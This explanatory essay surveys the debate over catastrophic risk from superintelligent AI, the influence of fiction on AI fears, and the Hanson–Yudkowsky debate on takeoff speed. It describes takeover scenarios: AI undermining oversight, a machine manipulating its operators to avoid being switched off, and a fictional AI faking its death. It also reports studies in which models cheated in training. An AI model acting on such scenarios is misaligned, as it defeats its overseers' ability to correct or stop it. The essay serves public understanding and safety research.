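# Long-term risk from superintelligent AI: optimists, pessimists and the case for dialogue between them

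## What optimists and pessimists disagree about

The long-term risk from superintelligent AI is the possibility that AI systems far more capable than people will escape human control and permanently harm humanity, or even cause its extinction. Alan Turing, Norbert Wiener and I. J. Good, all founders of computing, raised this possibility. Most AI researchers ignored it for decades, partly because such machines seemed very distant. In 2026, people who have thought about the risk for years still disagree sharply. *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all* (Franzen, 2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at the AI company Anthropic, puts the chance that AI causes human extinction within the next decade above 10%. In *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander*, the psychologist Steven Pinker (2026) calls most such scenarios "preposterous".

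### Terms

A superintelligence is an AI system that far exceeds the best humans at almost every intellectual task. Strong AGI (artificial general intelligence) is a lower bar, which an AI meets if it can do virtually everything top humans can do at a computer, including learning new work and acting on its own. Two teams with opposed forecasts agreed on roughly this definition of strong AGI in a joint essay for Asterisk, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, which uses the shorthand "humans in the cloud". The difference between strong AGI and superintelligence may matter less to the risk than it seems. *AI Survival Stories* (2026), by the philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, points out that millions of human-level AIs in charge of large parts of the economy and of weapons systems might threaten humanity even if none were superintelligent.

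Alignment means making an AI system pursue what its developers and users intend. Developers cannot fully predict or control what a system learns in training, so it may end up pursuing something else. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review by more than 100 experts, describes an agent that researchers trained to collect a coin. During training, the coin was always in the same place. When the researchers moved it, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot.

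The serious worry about misalignment is loss of control, a state in which people can no longer correct, stop or replace the AI systems that affect them. A system that can only play a coin game doesn't pose this risk, even if it is misaligned. Bengio and colleagues count a situation as loss of control only if regaining control would be extremely costly or impossible. They focus on AI that actively undermines oversight, and treat separately a passive form in which people rely on AI for so many decisions that they gradually lose control.

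Losing control also differs from extinction. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) notes that the outcomes of a permanent loss of control would vary in severity. Humanity might survive in a dystopia, or with no say in its own affairs. Cappelen and colleagues distinguish extinction, a drastic fall in population lasting thousands of years, a loss of autonomy in which people can no longer make meaningful choices, and a milder case in which AI holds political power but leaves people a good deal of personal freedom. They exclude the milder case from "existential risk" and consider the next few thousand years. Hubinger's figure covers only extinction within ten years. So a P(doom), a person's stated probability that AI causes human extinction or a comparable permanent disaster, means little unless we know which outcomes and what period it covers.

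Optimists and pessimists argue mainly about disasters that no human wanted, and misuse by people is a separate danger. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) classifies events that kill all or almost all humans by who intended the killing: a state, an institution, an individual, the AI itself, or nobody. The two dangers can overlap, since a person could instruct an AI to undermine human control.

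### What AI can do in December 2026

Optimists and pessimists disagree about the successors of today's AI systems. Today's systems are already far more capable than the chatbots of 2023. In November the mathematician Levent Alpöge and Anthropic's model Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that had stood since 1859. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI #196* that the company then used Claude to cut the proof from 17.4 million lines of computer-checkable code to 76,000. An OpenAI model had already solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. In February Bengio and colleagues estimated that AI agents could reliably finish programming jobs that take a person about half an hour; agents now often finish software jobs that would take a skilled person a day or more. AI also writes much of the code at the leading companies. The strongest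 public models, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, remain uneven. The next issue of the same newsletter, *AI #197* (2026), rates Astra as highly intelligent but a step back in many kinds of usefulness. An October review, *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026), concludes that current and near-term models may have some of the properties needed to escape human control, though the evidence is still weak. The review attributes this weakness to immature testing and warns against treating weak evidence as a sign of low risk.

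### The argument as a chain

The pessimists' case depends on four claims: developers build superintelligent AI, its goals differ from human goals, it can act on those goals, and human defences fail. If any one of these is false, catastrophe will not happen this way.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares give a short version of the pessimists' argument in *Are you just pessimistic?*, a page of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They say that researchers are trying to build AI far smarter than any human and will probably succeed, that current methods give people very little say over where such AI would steer the future, and that most of the directions it could take are bad. They leave implicit that the AI would be able to act on its goals and that defences against it would fail, presumably because they think both follow once a system is far smarter than its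 opponents. Many optimists disagree that both follow.

Pinker objects to the idea of superintelligence itself. He denies that intelligence is a quantity of power that can be extrapolated from animals to people to machines. He sees any intelligent system as a mechanism that solves some problems well and others badly, and that can learn about the world only by observation and experiment. The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander (2026), in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, replies that he doesn't need such a theory of intelligence, because each generation of models has been smarter than the last and nobody has given a good reason for progress to stop just short of human level. The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan have more doubts about how soon strong AGI will arrive than about whether it is possible. They expect it to require long feedback from real-world use,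 which would slow its arrival and its spread through the economy.

A worldwide ban would also keep such AI from existing, though believing in a ban is not really optimism about the technology. According to Cappelen and colleagues, the obstacle is that developers are in a race in which each gains by continuing and everyone shares the danger. Yudkowsky and Soares still put their hope in a ban.

An optimist can accept that AI will become superintelligent but deny that it would want anything harmful. Cappelen and colleagues observe that humanity could survive if AI lacked perfect morals but was indifferent to people, for instance because it was absorbed in obscure mathematics. They doubt that this indifference would last. Companies want AI workers that advance one firm's interests against another's, and a laboratory whose AI ignored everyone would go back and build a more useful one. They also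 appeal to instrumental convergence, the claim that agents with very different goals will share intermediate aims, such as staying switched on and gaining resources. The critic Rory Svarc defended the prospects of alignment, and in response Cappelen and colleagues question whether humanity could deter AIs vastly more powerful than itself.

The investor Marc Andreessen thinks the pessimists contradict themselves. As *Why They Disagree* (2025) reconstructs his reasoning, they describe an AI capable enough to destroy the world yet so limited that a bug or blind rule-following derails it. He also considers their argument unfalsifiable and closer to religion than to science. The charge of contradiction has some force against stories of a machine that takes a careless order too literally, but much less against the possibility of a machine that understands what people want and pursues something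 else. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio has this possibility in mind in *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks* when he distinguishes knowing what people want from acting on it.

Optimists and pessimists also disagree about whether an AI that wanted to cause harm would be able to. Narayanan and Kapoor argue in AI Snake Oil's *AGI is not a milestone* that fears of catastrophe often confuse capability with power. A very capable system may still have few opportunities to act. Bengio and colleagues break those opportunities down into the importance of the systems an AI touches, the channels through which it can affect the world, and the actions it has permission to take. An AI with access to cloud computing has opportunities that a customer-service chatbot lacks. People set the limits on these opportunities, so they could in principle keep them strict. Pessimists reply that competition rewards whoever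 loosens the limits, and that an AI without a body can still persuade or pay people to act for it.

Optimists and pessimists disagree less about defences than they appear to. In the joint essay, Kapoor and Narayanan accept that nobody has solved alignment and want developers to treat every AI system as possibly misaligned, but they expect other forms of control to be enough. Their co-authors from the forecasting project AI 2027 agree about weaker systems, but expect those controls to fail as AI becomes increasingly superhuman. Cappelen and colleagues also expect defences to fail. They argue that every safeguard depends on something fallible, such as a human overseer or a shutdown switch, so small risks build up over thousands of years. Much of that argument depends on the long horizon, so someone who claims only that defences will hold for the next few decades can accept most of it.

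Some sceptics don't fit on a single link of the argument. *Taxonomy of AI-risk counterarguments* sorts sceptics by where they stop accepting the argument. It uses five headings, with nicknames such as "Fizzlers" and "Solvabilists", and lists many positions under them.

### Bengio's formula

In his *FAQ*, written when GPT-4 was still new, Bengio turned a similar chain into arithmetic. He asked readers to assign a probability to each of four statements, all on the assumption that society makes no relevant change to regulation:

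- A: within ten years, people will know how to build a superhuman AI system at a cost that a midsize company can afford.
- B: given A, someone will intentionally instruct such an AI to achieve something catastrophic.
- C: given A, someone will instruct such an AI in ways that make it autonomous and dangerously misaligned, for instance with a strong goal of preserving itself.
- D: given A and at least one of B and C, existing defensive measures will protect humanity from catastrophe.

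The risk is then approximately

PA × (1 − (1 − PB) × (1 − PC)) × (1 − PD)

The middle factor is the probability that B or C happens, or both. (1 − PB) is the chance that nobody misuses the AI, and (1 − PC) is the chance that nobody launches a misaligned one. If B and C are independent, multiplying these gives the chance that neither happens, and subtracting the product from 1 gives the chance that at least one does. D is the only good outcome of the four, so the formula uses 1 − PD, the chance that defences fail.

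Take two invented people, one worried and one relaxed.

| | PA | PB | PC | PD | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worried | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.5 | about 11% |
| Relaxed | 0.3 | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.9 | about 0.2% |

The worried person puts the chance that anyone turns such AI to harm at 1 − 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.37, which gives a total risk of 0.6 × 0.37 × 0.5 = 0.111. The relaxed person puts that chance at 1 − 0.98 × 0.95 = 0.069, which gives a total of 0.3 × 0.069 × 0.1 = 0.00207. The totals differ by a factor of about 54, although the two people differ only by a factor of 2 on whether such AI arrives, and by a factor of about 5 both on whether anyone turns it to harm and on whether the defences fail. Neither is certain of any answer, and each might find the other's answer to any single question arguable but still think the other's total is absurd.

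The result covers more than the probability of extinction through loss of control. It includes deliberate misuse (B), and setting PB to zero lowers the totals to 9% and 0.15%. Bengio also counts severe damage to human rights and democracy as catastrophic.

Cappelen and colleagues run a comparable calculation with four layers of safety, each of which matters only if the earlier ones have failed. If each layer has a 50% chance of holding, the chance of destruction is 6.25%. If each has a 10% chance, it rises to about 66%, and if each has a 90% chance, it falls to 0.01%. They conclude that ruling out any significant risk requires unreasonable confidence. That conclusion depends on the probabilities assigned to the layers, which the calculation takes as given. Adding more layers with middling probabilities would also lower the total, even without new evidence.

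### The labels, and a third group

In this dispute, "optimist" and "pessimist" describe forecasts about one risk, catastrophe through loss of control of AI. Pinker, Franzen and Jerry Kaplan are optimists only in the sense that they think such a catastrophe very unlikely. Pinker accepts that AI's dangers are real. Franzen fears that some people will use AI to oppress and kill others, though he does not expect it to kill everyone. In Lehmann's (2026) interview, *AI Doomers Are Wrong, Says AI Veteran Jerry Kaplan*, Kaplan also says the real risks lie elsewhere.

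The label "pessimist" describes character no better than "optimist" does. Pinker (2026), in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*, notes that Alexander has put the probability that AI extinguishes humanity at between one in five and one in three, without giving dates. Yudkowsky and Soares are more alarmed than Alexander, but they reject the word "pessimist" and call themselves realists. They are keener than the average person on nuclear power, genetic engineering and many other technologies, and somewhat less worried about nuclear war and worst-case climate change. They think superintelligence is a special case because no other technology thinks for itself or plots ways to escape.

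A third group thinks the whole argument is a distraction. Richards, Agüera y Arcas and Lajoie, in *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, warn that attention to extinction may keep society from dealing with the harm AI does now. The science writer Philip Ball, in *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, argues that the AI industry imposed the extinction story. Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, responds that experts without company ties are just as worried, citing a 2024 survey of mostly academic researchers. Bengio answers the charge of distraction with an analogy to climate change, where today's droughts are no reason to ignore future sea-level rise. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) sets out the premises of a related argument, that the real problem is human frailty. According to this argument, AI can threaten humanity only through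 human failings, and there are good reasons to work on those failings anyway, so work on AI takeover needs few resources of its own. The last step is weak because general work on human failings might not be enough.

In *The overlooked divide in the AI debate*, the mathematician Olle Häggström describes two camps of AI critics. One thinks AI is dangerous because it is too stupid, judging loan applicants unfairly and making things up. The other, which includes Häggström, fears that AI is becoming too smart. He thinks this split may run deeper than the one between optimists and critics. He had hoped the two camps could unite against the AI companies, since both want far-reaching regulation, but he has grown less confident that they can. He writes that the first camp tends to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, when it discusses it at all.

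## How far science fiction shaped the fear of AI

Novelists and playwrights described machines displacing humanity long before anyone built an electronic computer, and some of the scientists who later took the possibility seriously had read their work. People who dismiss superintelligence as science fiction are therefore partly right about its history, but that history doesn't show that stories made the public afraid of AI, or that the fear is mistaken.

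### Novelists and scientists, 1863 to 1993

In June 1863, less than four years after Darwin published *On the Origin of Species*, The Press, a newspaper in Christchurch, New Zealand, printed a letter titled *Darwin Among the Machines*. It was signed "Cellarius", a pseudonym of Samuel Butler, who later became a well-known satirist. Butler treated machines as a new kingdom of life that was developing much faster than animals or plants. In his account, machines' usefulness to people played the role that natural selection plays among animals. He reasoned that people were creating their own successors by giving machines more and more power to regulate themselves.

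Butler's machines feel no jealousy, greed or ambition. They treat people about as well as people treat horses and dogs, because they depend on people to build, feed and repair them. They gain supremacy because more and more people spend their lives tending them. Butler ended the letter by calling for "war to the death" against every machine, adding that if this was already impossible, humanity was already enslaved. The letter is satire, but its scenario closely resembles the passive loss of control that safety researchers now describe.

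The letter grew into the novel *Erewhon*, published in 1872. Butler recalled in a preface that the letter was the first part of the book he wrote. Alan Turing read *Erewhon* when he was young, and his mother thought it might have set him thinking about building an intelligent machine. He listed its chapters on machines in the bibliography of his 1950 paper on machine intelligence. In a talk the next year, he said that thinking machines would soon outstrip people, and that at some stage "we should have to expect the machines to take control", as in *Erewhon*. This is the clearest case of a founder of computing borrowing the idea of a takeover from a novelist. Turing also gave his own reasons for expecting it, which were that the machines would not die and could sharpen their wits by talking to each other. Historians still disagree about how much he was joking.

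The violent version of the story owes much to the Czech writer Karel Čapek, whose play *R.U.R.* (1920) introduced the word "robot", from the Czech *robota*, meaning work. According to The Public Domain Review's *Karel Čapek's Letters from England (1925)*, the play's mass-manufactured androids gain the power to destroy the human race. *Prove You're Not a Robot*, in the Los Angeles Review of Books, connects the new word with an existing anxiety about automata, that humanlike machines would become machinelike humans. The play was an immediate success in the United States (Kinyon, 1999, *The Phenomenology of Robots*).

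Čapek's robots were artificial people based on chemistry. *A "robot" should be chemical, not steel* (Ars Technica, 2024) describes a 1935 newspaper column in which he complained that "robot" had come to mean a machine. The difference matters for the later argument about AI because manufactured workers who resemble human beings have an obvious motive to rise up against the people who use them, while a steel machine has none unless the writer supplies one. Many later writers kept the uprising even though their robots were machines.

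Isaac Asimov, a scientist as well as a novelist, thought of robots as tools and made their safety a matter of design. His fictional Three Laws of Robotics forbid a robot to harm people, require it to obey them, and allow it to protect itself only when this conflicts with neither duty. *The Singularity Controversy* (Eden, 2016), a report for policymakers, quotes Asimov comparing the Laws to the device that cuts the power to a faulty electric tool before it can shock the user.

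Jack Williamson's story "With Folded Hands" (1947) showed how such a design could fail. Muehlhauser (2012) includes it in *AI Risk & Opportunity*, a timeline of early ideas about the danger. The machines in the story follow a rule to serve people, obey them and guard them from harm. They apply the rule so thoroughly that they interfere with every part of life and lobotomise anyone who resists. The harm comes from the rule, which leaves out most of what people value, rather than from any malice in the machines.

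I. J. Good, a mathematician who had broken German codes with Turing during the Second World War, turned the idea of runaway machines into a short argument. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), he defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better ones, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. Good found it curious that people so seldom made this point outside science fiction, and added, "It is sometimes worthwhile to take science fiction seriously." The blog flyingpenguin reproduces both remarks in *Good 1964*, but others who quote the passage tend to omit them. For example, a profile of Good from the archives of Virginia Tech, where he taught for decades, ends the quotation just before them.

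Good also considered a remedy that Turing had mentioned in 1951, switching off the power at strategic moments. According to Muehlhauser, Good explained in 1970 why this might not work. The machine could recommend its own operators, make sure they were well paid, and choose older men who didn't fear losing their jobs. It could then replace them with robots. Good concluded that people should watch the machine's motivation, as they do with politicians. His scenario resembles the outline of a story, but his argument doesn't depend on fiction.

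Some novels anticipated later theory in more detail. In D. F. Jones's *Colossus* (1966), the United States and the Soviet Union race to build superintelligent computers, and one of them improves itself enough to take over the planet. In Thomas J. Ryan's *The Adolescence of P1* (1977), a self-spreading program makes itself more intelligent, seeks resources and its own survival, and fakes its death so that it can grow in secret. Theorists published general arguments about such intermediate aims only decades later. Muehlhauser's timeline shows that the novels came earlier, but not that the theorists learned from them. Muehlhauser also describes the old plots in modern theoretical terms, which makes the match look closer than it may have seemed to readers at the time.

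Scientists influenced fiction too. Good advised Stanley Kubrick on *2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968), and so did Marvin Minsky, one of the best-known AI researchers of the time. These two leading experts helped make the film's computer, HAL, believable to audiences, some of whom learned to fear AI from watching it turn on its crew. According to the entry *Minsky, Marvin* in The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction, Kubrick consulted Minsky on whether a talking, sentient computer was plausible by 2001. Minsky later co-wrote a science fiction novel.

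Vernor Vinge worked in the mathematics department at San Diego State University and wrote science fiction, including early stories about enhanced minds and computer networks. His *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography* dates his first printed piece on the singularity to January 1983, in the magazine Omni. The version that became widely known was Vinge (1993), *The Coming Technological Singularity*, which he presented at a symposium sponsored by NASA. He predicted that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years and that the human era would end soon afterwards. He said he would be surprised if superhuman intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030.

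Vinge took the word "singularity" from a remark by the mathematician John von Neumann and the mechanism from Good. He quoted Good at length but left out the lines about science fiction. He did, however, suggest that writers of "hard" science fiction, who try to work out in detail what technology may do, had felt the effect first. They found they could no longer imagine the future past a certain point, and that point kept moving closer.

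In 1993 Vinge also used fiction to test possible remedies. Discussing Asimov's Laws, he argued that rules strict enough to be safe would make a machine less capable, so competition would favour more dangerous machines without them. He also cited Frank Herbert's *Dune*, in which a religious commandment forbids thinking machines, but thought a real ban would only ensure that someone else built them first. Sci Phi Journal traces the name of Herbert's revolt against the machines, the "Butlerian Jihad", to Samuel Butler, who had made a similar proposal in jest in 1863.

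In 1959 Good wrote that an explosion of machine design might lead to utopia or to "the extermination of the human race", depending on how the machines handled the problem. Vinge's later complaint that Good had not pursued the most disturbing consequences of his idea is therefore fair to the 1965 passage but not to Good's work as a whole.

### Film plots and the scientific argument

In 2016 Eden, who had edited a book of exchanges between supporters and critics of the singularity, complained that the public debate had confused serious hypotheses with blockbuster plots. In the *Terminator* films, a hostile superintelligence called Skynet sends robots to kill people. In *The Matrix*, AIs farm human bodies for electricity, which Eden calls highly unlikely, since a body produces only about as much as a potato. He said nearly all informed accounts of the singularity reject the idea of a robot uprising,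 yet critics kept attacking it and sometimes attributed film plots to authors who had disowned them.

Eden wrote that the danger in the serious accounts comes from indifference. People keep pigs in cramped cages because they like bacon, not because they wish to enslave pigs. Hunters wiped out the sea mink without setting out to exterminate it. A road builder destroys an anthill because it is in the way. Eden's technical example is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's factory AI. Its highest goal is to make paperclips, so it converts first the Earth and then parts of space into places to make them. In a subtler case, Eden added, an AI that means well but doesn't understand values such as freedom might conclude that people would be best off permanently drugged.

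The argument that superintelligent AI is dangerous doesn't depend on machines hating anybody, so the common objection that they wouldn't doesn't answer it. "Don't Fear the Terminator", a 2019 essay by the AI researcher Yann LeCun and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador, refers to the film in its title, but the debate that followed was about whether an AI would seek control for reasons other than hatred.

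Eden's division between Hollywood and science is too neat, though. Written fiction doesn't fall on Hollywood's side, since Butler's machines rule kindly and Williamson's are devoted servants. Some films don't fit either. Eden himself exempts *2001* and *Ex Machina* from his criticism, and even Skynet has a motive that theorists would recognise: in *Terminator 2* it attacks after its operators try to switch it off. An indifferent AI that needed to stay switched on might treat its operators in much the same way, and its lack of hatred would make little practical difference to the people it harmed.

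Eden's other weak point is his argument that people expect AI to develop emotions and needs because they project themselves onto it, and that they have no reason to assume such traits would appear spontaneously. That was reasonable for programs that engineers write by hand. But language models learn from vast amounts of human writing, so they can pick up human patterns of behaviour without any engineer intending it. Those patterns could include the behaviour of fictional AIs.

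### What people fear, and whether films taught them to

The largest body of survey evidence on where people learn about AI predates ChatGPT. *Exciting, Useful, Worrying, Futuristic* (Kelley, Yang and colleagues, 2021), written mostly by Google employees, reports an Ipsos survey of 10,005 people in eight countries in July 2019. Asked where they had learned about AI, 45% of respondents named social media, 42% television reports and 40% films or television shows. Only 13% named their own experience of products that use AI. Fiction was therefore one of the main sources, named almost as often as television reports.

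Kelley and colleagues also asked an open question about what feelings the phrase "artificial intelligence" brought to mind, and sorted the answers into groups. An answer could belong to several groups or none. The "Futuristic" group included plain mentions of the future or advanced technology as well as robots, aliens, Skynet and film titles.

| Country | Worrying | Exciting | Futuristic | Expect AI to be mostly bad for society |
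|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canada | 33% | 14% | 21% | 15% |
| Australia | 31% | 17% | 22% | 14% |
| France | 31% | 10% | 20% | 14% |
| United States | 30% | 15% | 19% | 17% |
| Brazil | 21% | 23% | 34% | 7% |
| South Korea | 14% | 6% | 38% | 8% |
| Nigeria | 11% | 25% | 19% | 4% |
| India | 9% | 36% | 24% | 8% |

The last column covers only people who had heard of AI. The respondents came from online panels, which are less representative in Brazil, India and Nigeria, and Indian panelists are known for giving agreeable answers.

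Some respondents associated AI's dangers with films. An American asked whether nobody watched films or read science fiction, since it "ALWAYS ends badly". An Australian was amazed by the technology but feared "the beginning of the end (a la Terminator)". But the national figures give little support to the idea that futuristic associations drive worry. Respondents in South Korea and Brazil gave the most futuristic answers but worried less than those in the four richer Western countries. This is weak evidence against an effect of fiction, because the futuristic category is broad and the countries differ in many other ways.

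Exposure to films is also too common to explain much about who is afraid. Kelley and colleagues cite a 2016 CBS News survey in which only 19% of respondents had seen none of several AI films such as *The Terminator* and *I, Robot*. If about four in five Americans had seen at least one, the films can't easily explain why 30% expressed worry in 2019 and the majority did not, though they might have raised everyone's worry a little. Newspapers are unlikely to explain the difference either, since an analysis cited by Kelley and colleagues found the New York Times's coverage of AI consistently more optimistic than pessimistic.

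When asked directly, many people in the eight countries expected more ordinary harms. Across the whole sample, 53% thought AI would lead to more lost jobs, while 22% thought it would create more jobs. In addition, 52% expected less privacy and 46% expected weaker personal relationships. People can form any of these views from their experience of workplaces or phones, without having seen a film about robots.

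Stephen Cave, Kate Coughlan and Kanta Dihal tested reactions to the stories themselves in a 2019 survey of the UK public. Earlier work by Cave and Dihal had sorted hopes and fears about AI into four pairs, which Abbonato (2024) summarises in *Public sentiments on the fourth industrial revolution*:

- Immortality through medicine, or the loss of what makes people human.
- Freedom from work, or becoming obsolete.
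- The satisfaction of every desire, or people turning to machines instead of each other.
- Security and military dominance, or a machine uprising.

Respondents said how they felt about all eight stories, four of which were hopeful. Only two, about AI making life easier and making it longer, produced more excitement than concern. The other two hopeful stories worried people more than they excited them, which a frightening plot alone can't explain. People may distrust whoever would own the technology, and many respondents felt they had no influence over how AI develops.

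More recent polling in the United States again shows that people worry about everyday life. In June 2025 the Pew Research Center asked about 5,000 adults how they felt about the growing use of AI. Half were more concerned than excited, and a tenth were more excited than concerned. Among people who rated the risks to society as high, the most common reason was that AI would weaken human skills and relationships, a worry similar to Butler's.

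These surveys measure what people think and what they have seen, so they can't show that watching a film made someone afraid. Anxious people may choose more films about hostile machines, and an interest in technology may lead to both the films and the worry. To isolate the effect, researchers would have to show such a film to people chosen at random, show something else to a comparison group, and ask both groups about AI some weeks later. Even then, they would measure the effect of one film on adults who had already seen many. These stories have been told for more than a century, so researchers couldn't find a group that had never heard them. The surveys suggest that fiction gives people much of their vocabulary and imagery for AI, but its effect on how much they fear AI remains uncertain.

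### Does the origin in fiction matter?

Even if most people got the idea from fiction, it could still be true. Good's argument has a premise about what intelligent machines can do and a conclusion about what they would do next. Refuting it requires showing that the premise is wrong or that the conclusion doesn't follow, which finding the same conclusion in a novel doesn't do.

The origin of a belief can still affect how much agreement about it counts as evidence. If a million people expect a machine uprising because they all saw the same film, their agreement is no more evidence than the film itself, which was made to entertain. Turing, Good and Vinge all drew on fiction, so their agreement is also weaker evidence than it would be if each had reached the idea independently. The remedy is to examine the reasons they gave, such as Good's argument about power switches, rather than count how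 many people agreed.

In *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence*, Belsunces Gonçalves (2025) calls AGI a "sociotechnical fiction", something imagined that people don't recognise as fiction because it comes from within science and technology. He argues that technology leaders and investors promise to transform civilisation at some vague future time, and that these promises keep attracting money and attention because nobody can check them now. In his view, talk of existential risk serves the same purpose, because it presents private companies as the guardians of humanity's future and makes democratic regulation look out of date.

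This argument about who gains from a belief gives readers good reason to examine the companies' claims more strictly, but it doesn't show whether AI will be dangerous, because a real danger can also be profitable to talk about. Some of the predictions are also specific enough to check. Good wrote that an ultraintelligent machine would more likely than not be built in the twentieth century, and he was wrong. The period Vinge gave ends in 2030. A missed date is evidence that the person misjudged the timing, but it is much weaker evidence against the claim that such a machine could improve itself once it existed.

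Vivid stories may do more damage to people's sense of probability. Each added detail makes a story easier to picture but less likely, because more things have to happen together. In the early 1980s the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman found that even professional forecasters judged a Soviet invasion of Poland followed by a break in relations between the superpowers to be more likely than a break in relations alone.

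Judging the whole danger of AI by the killer robots in films can push opinion in either direction. Suppose someone gives a 5% chance that AI escapes human control this century, and thinks that one such case in fifty would involve an army of killer robots. The chance of a robot war is then 0.1%. Someone who has just seen a film about one might find it so easy to imagine that they put it at 10%, which is impossible if the whole danger is only 5%. Another person might rightly find the robot war absurd and conclude that there is nothing to fear, but ruling it out completely lowers the total only from 5% to 4.9%.

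Eden complained about this kind of dismissal, by critics who refuted the film and thought they had refuted the argument. The worried respondents who mentioned *Terminator* may have made the opposite mistake. Nobody has measured which mistake is more common, so we can't tell from the films' popularity whether the public is too afraid or not afraid enough.

### When AI systems learn from the stories

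Since Eden wrote, developers have begun training language models on text that includes decades of novels, journalism and research papers in which AI turns against people. A model might learn from this text how an AI is supposed to behave and act accordingly, which would make the fear partly self-fulfilling.

Researchers can test how texts affect a model more cleanly than how films affect people, because they can control what the model reads. In January 2025 Nathan Hu and colleagues at Anthropic gave models extra training on one of two sets of invented documents. One set described the company's model, Claude, as often cheating to get high scores in training, and the other said it never did. Neither set contained examples of the cheating. Models trained on the first set cheated more. Ordinary further training then removed the most severe behaviour.

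For *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), Cameron Tice and colleagues trained models with 6.9 billion parameters, small by current standards, and varied how much text about AI behaviour each one learned from in the first stage of training. Extra documents about misaligned AI made the models behave worse in tests, while extra documents about well-behaved AI cut their misalignment score from 45% to 9%. Later training weakened these effects but didn't remove them.

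Because the researchers changed the text, these results are evidence of causation, which the surveys of human audiences can't provide. However, they don't isolate the effect of fiction, because the documents were synthetic and a model's training data normally includes warnings by safety researchers as well as novels. The pessimists' own papers may therefore contribute to the problem. The effect might also be weaker or stronger in much larger models. But the fall from 45% to 9% came from adding text, so developers may be able to counter the old stories without removing them.

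## How fast AI could improve itself: the Hanson–Yudkowsky debate

Good said little about how long his intelligence explosion would take. Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, and Eliezer Yudkowsky argued about its speed in late 2008 on Overcoming Bias, a blog they shared. They debated again in person at the trading firm Jane Street Capital in June 2011, according to LessWrong's encyclopedia entry *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*. The book of the same name by Hanson and Yudkowsky (2013) collects the posts and a transcript of the later debate. "Foom" is their word for an AI raising its own abilities very quickly through recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces more capable AI systems.

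Speed matters because people correct most technologies by trial and error. If AI improves over decades, developers can find a fault in one system and fix it in the next, and rivals with comparable systems can limit the damage a bad one does. There would be no time for either if one system went from below human level to far above it in a few days. Even in a slower process, faults could go unnoticed if people stopped taking part. According to The Decoder, Anthropic worries that when AI systems build their own successors, rare cases of misalignment could become more common and harder to understand with each generation.

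Hanson listed conditions that affect how far one competitor can pull ahead of the rest. Leads grow when past wins make the next win easier or when quality depends on a few crucial choices, and shrink when rivals can copy each other, share technical standards or need each other's products. Yudkowsky accepted the list and added "recursivity", the speed at which a competitor's output feeds back into its own improvement. They disagreed mostly about how strong that feedback would be in an AI.

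### Yudkowsky's case and Hanson's

Yudkowsky distinguished the process that makes improvements from the things it improves. Natural selection produced cats, which are complicated, but cats did nothing to make natural selection work better. A few of its inventions, such as sexual reproduction, did, and evolution sped up. Similarly, each scientific discovery helps with the next, but the brains that make the discoveries are much the same as those of the first farmers. Yudkowsky argued that an AI that understood its own design could improve its ability to make improvements, and use each gain to find more.

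Critics could object that each further step might take exponentially more work. Yudkowsky's best example against this was human evolution. Natural selection acted on our ancestors with roughly constant force and doesn't seem to have needed exponentially more time for each step towards human intelligence. This is some evidence that returns to better brain design did not fall sharply on the way from ape to human, but only indirect evidence about what happens above the human level. Yudkowsky said such analogies were good for qualitative predictions at best.

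Yudkowsky didn't expect every self-improving program to take off. He thought a program too weak to improve itself much would stall, while one above some threshold would rapidly become far more capable, or "go foom". He wanted a theory that also explained the failures. Eurisko, an early AI program that revised its own rules of thumb, eventually stopped making progress. An optimising compiler, which rewrites software to run faster, doesn't keep getting faster when someone runs it repeatedly on its own code.

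Hanson began with an imaginary company, UberTool, which secretly improves its tools for making tools until it can dominate most industries. He asked what would convince an investor that the plan had even a tiny chance of success. The closest real case he knew of was that of Douglas Engelbart, who in 1962 proposed using computers to build a rapidly improving set of tools. In 1968 Engelbart's team showed a thousand computer professionals hypertext, video conferencing and the first mouse they had ever seen. Engelbart had understood the computer, the most powerful invention of his century, earlier and in more detail than almost anyone.

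Engelbart never claimed his team would take over the world, and it came nowhere near doing so. It lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and broke up. Its tools had not made it radically productive, even at improving the tools themselves. Hanson concluded that useful tools need "thousands of small insights", which usually accumulate among a large community of builders and users. He saw no reason why this should be different for a small team of AI minds.

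Yudkowsky thought Engelbart's feedback loop was too weak, because a better mouse doesn't change its inventor's brain. That is a reasonable answer, but it makes his theory hard to test, since no past inventor could redesign their own mind. Hanson complained that the theory was new and untested, whereas he was using ideas about economic growth that thousands of researchers had tested on other cases. He also tested Yudkowsky's theory against history as best he could. He took it to imply that writing and science had caused the great accelerations in human growth, and objected that few early farmers could write and that what people wrote didn't help farming much.

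Hanson saw three great accelerations in past growth, with the arrival of humans, farming and industry, and thought another might leave the economy doubling every month or so. He expected the gains to spread through the whole economy instead of staying inside one project. Yudkowsky accepted economic forecasts of this kind except for an invention that could rewrite itself. If the next big invention were a series of drugs that each added five IQ points, for example, he could believe in an economy that doubled every seven years.

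### A simple model

One equation captures much of the disagreement, though neither man's case depended on it:

dI/dt = c·I^k

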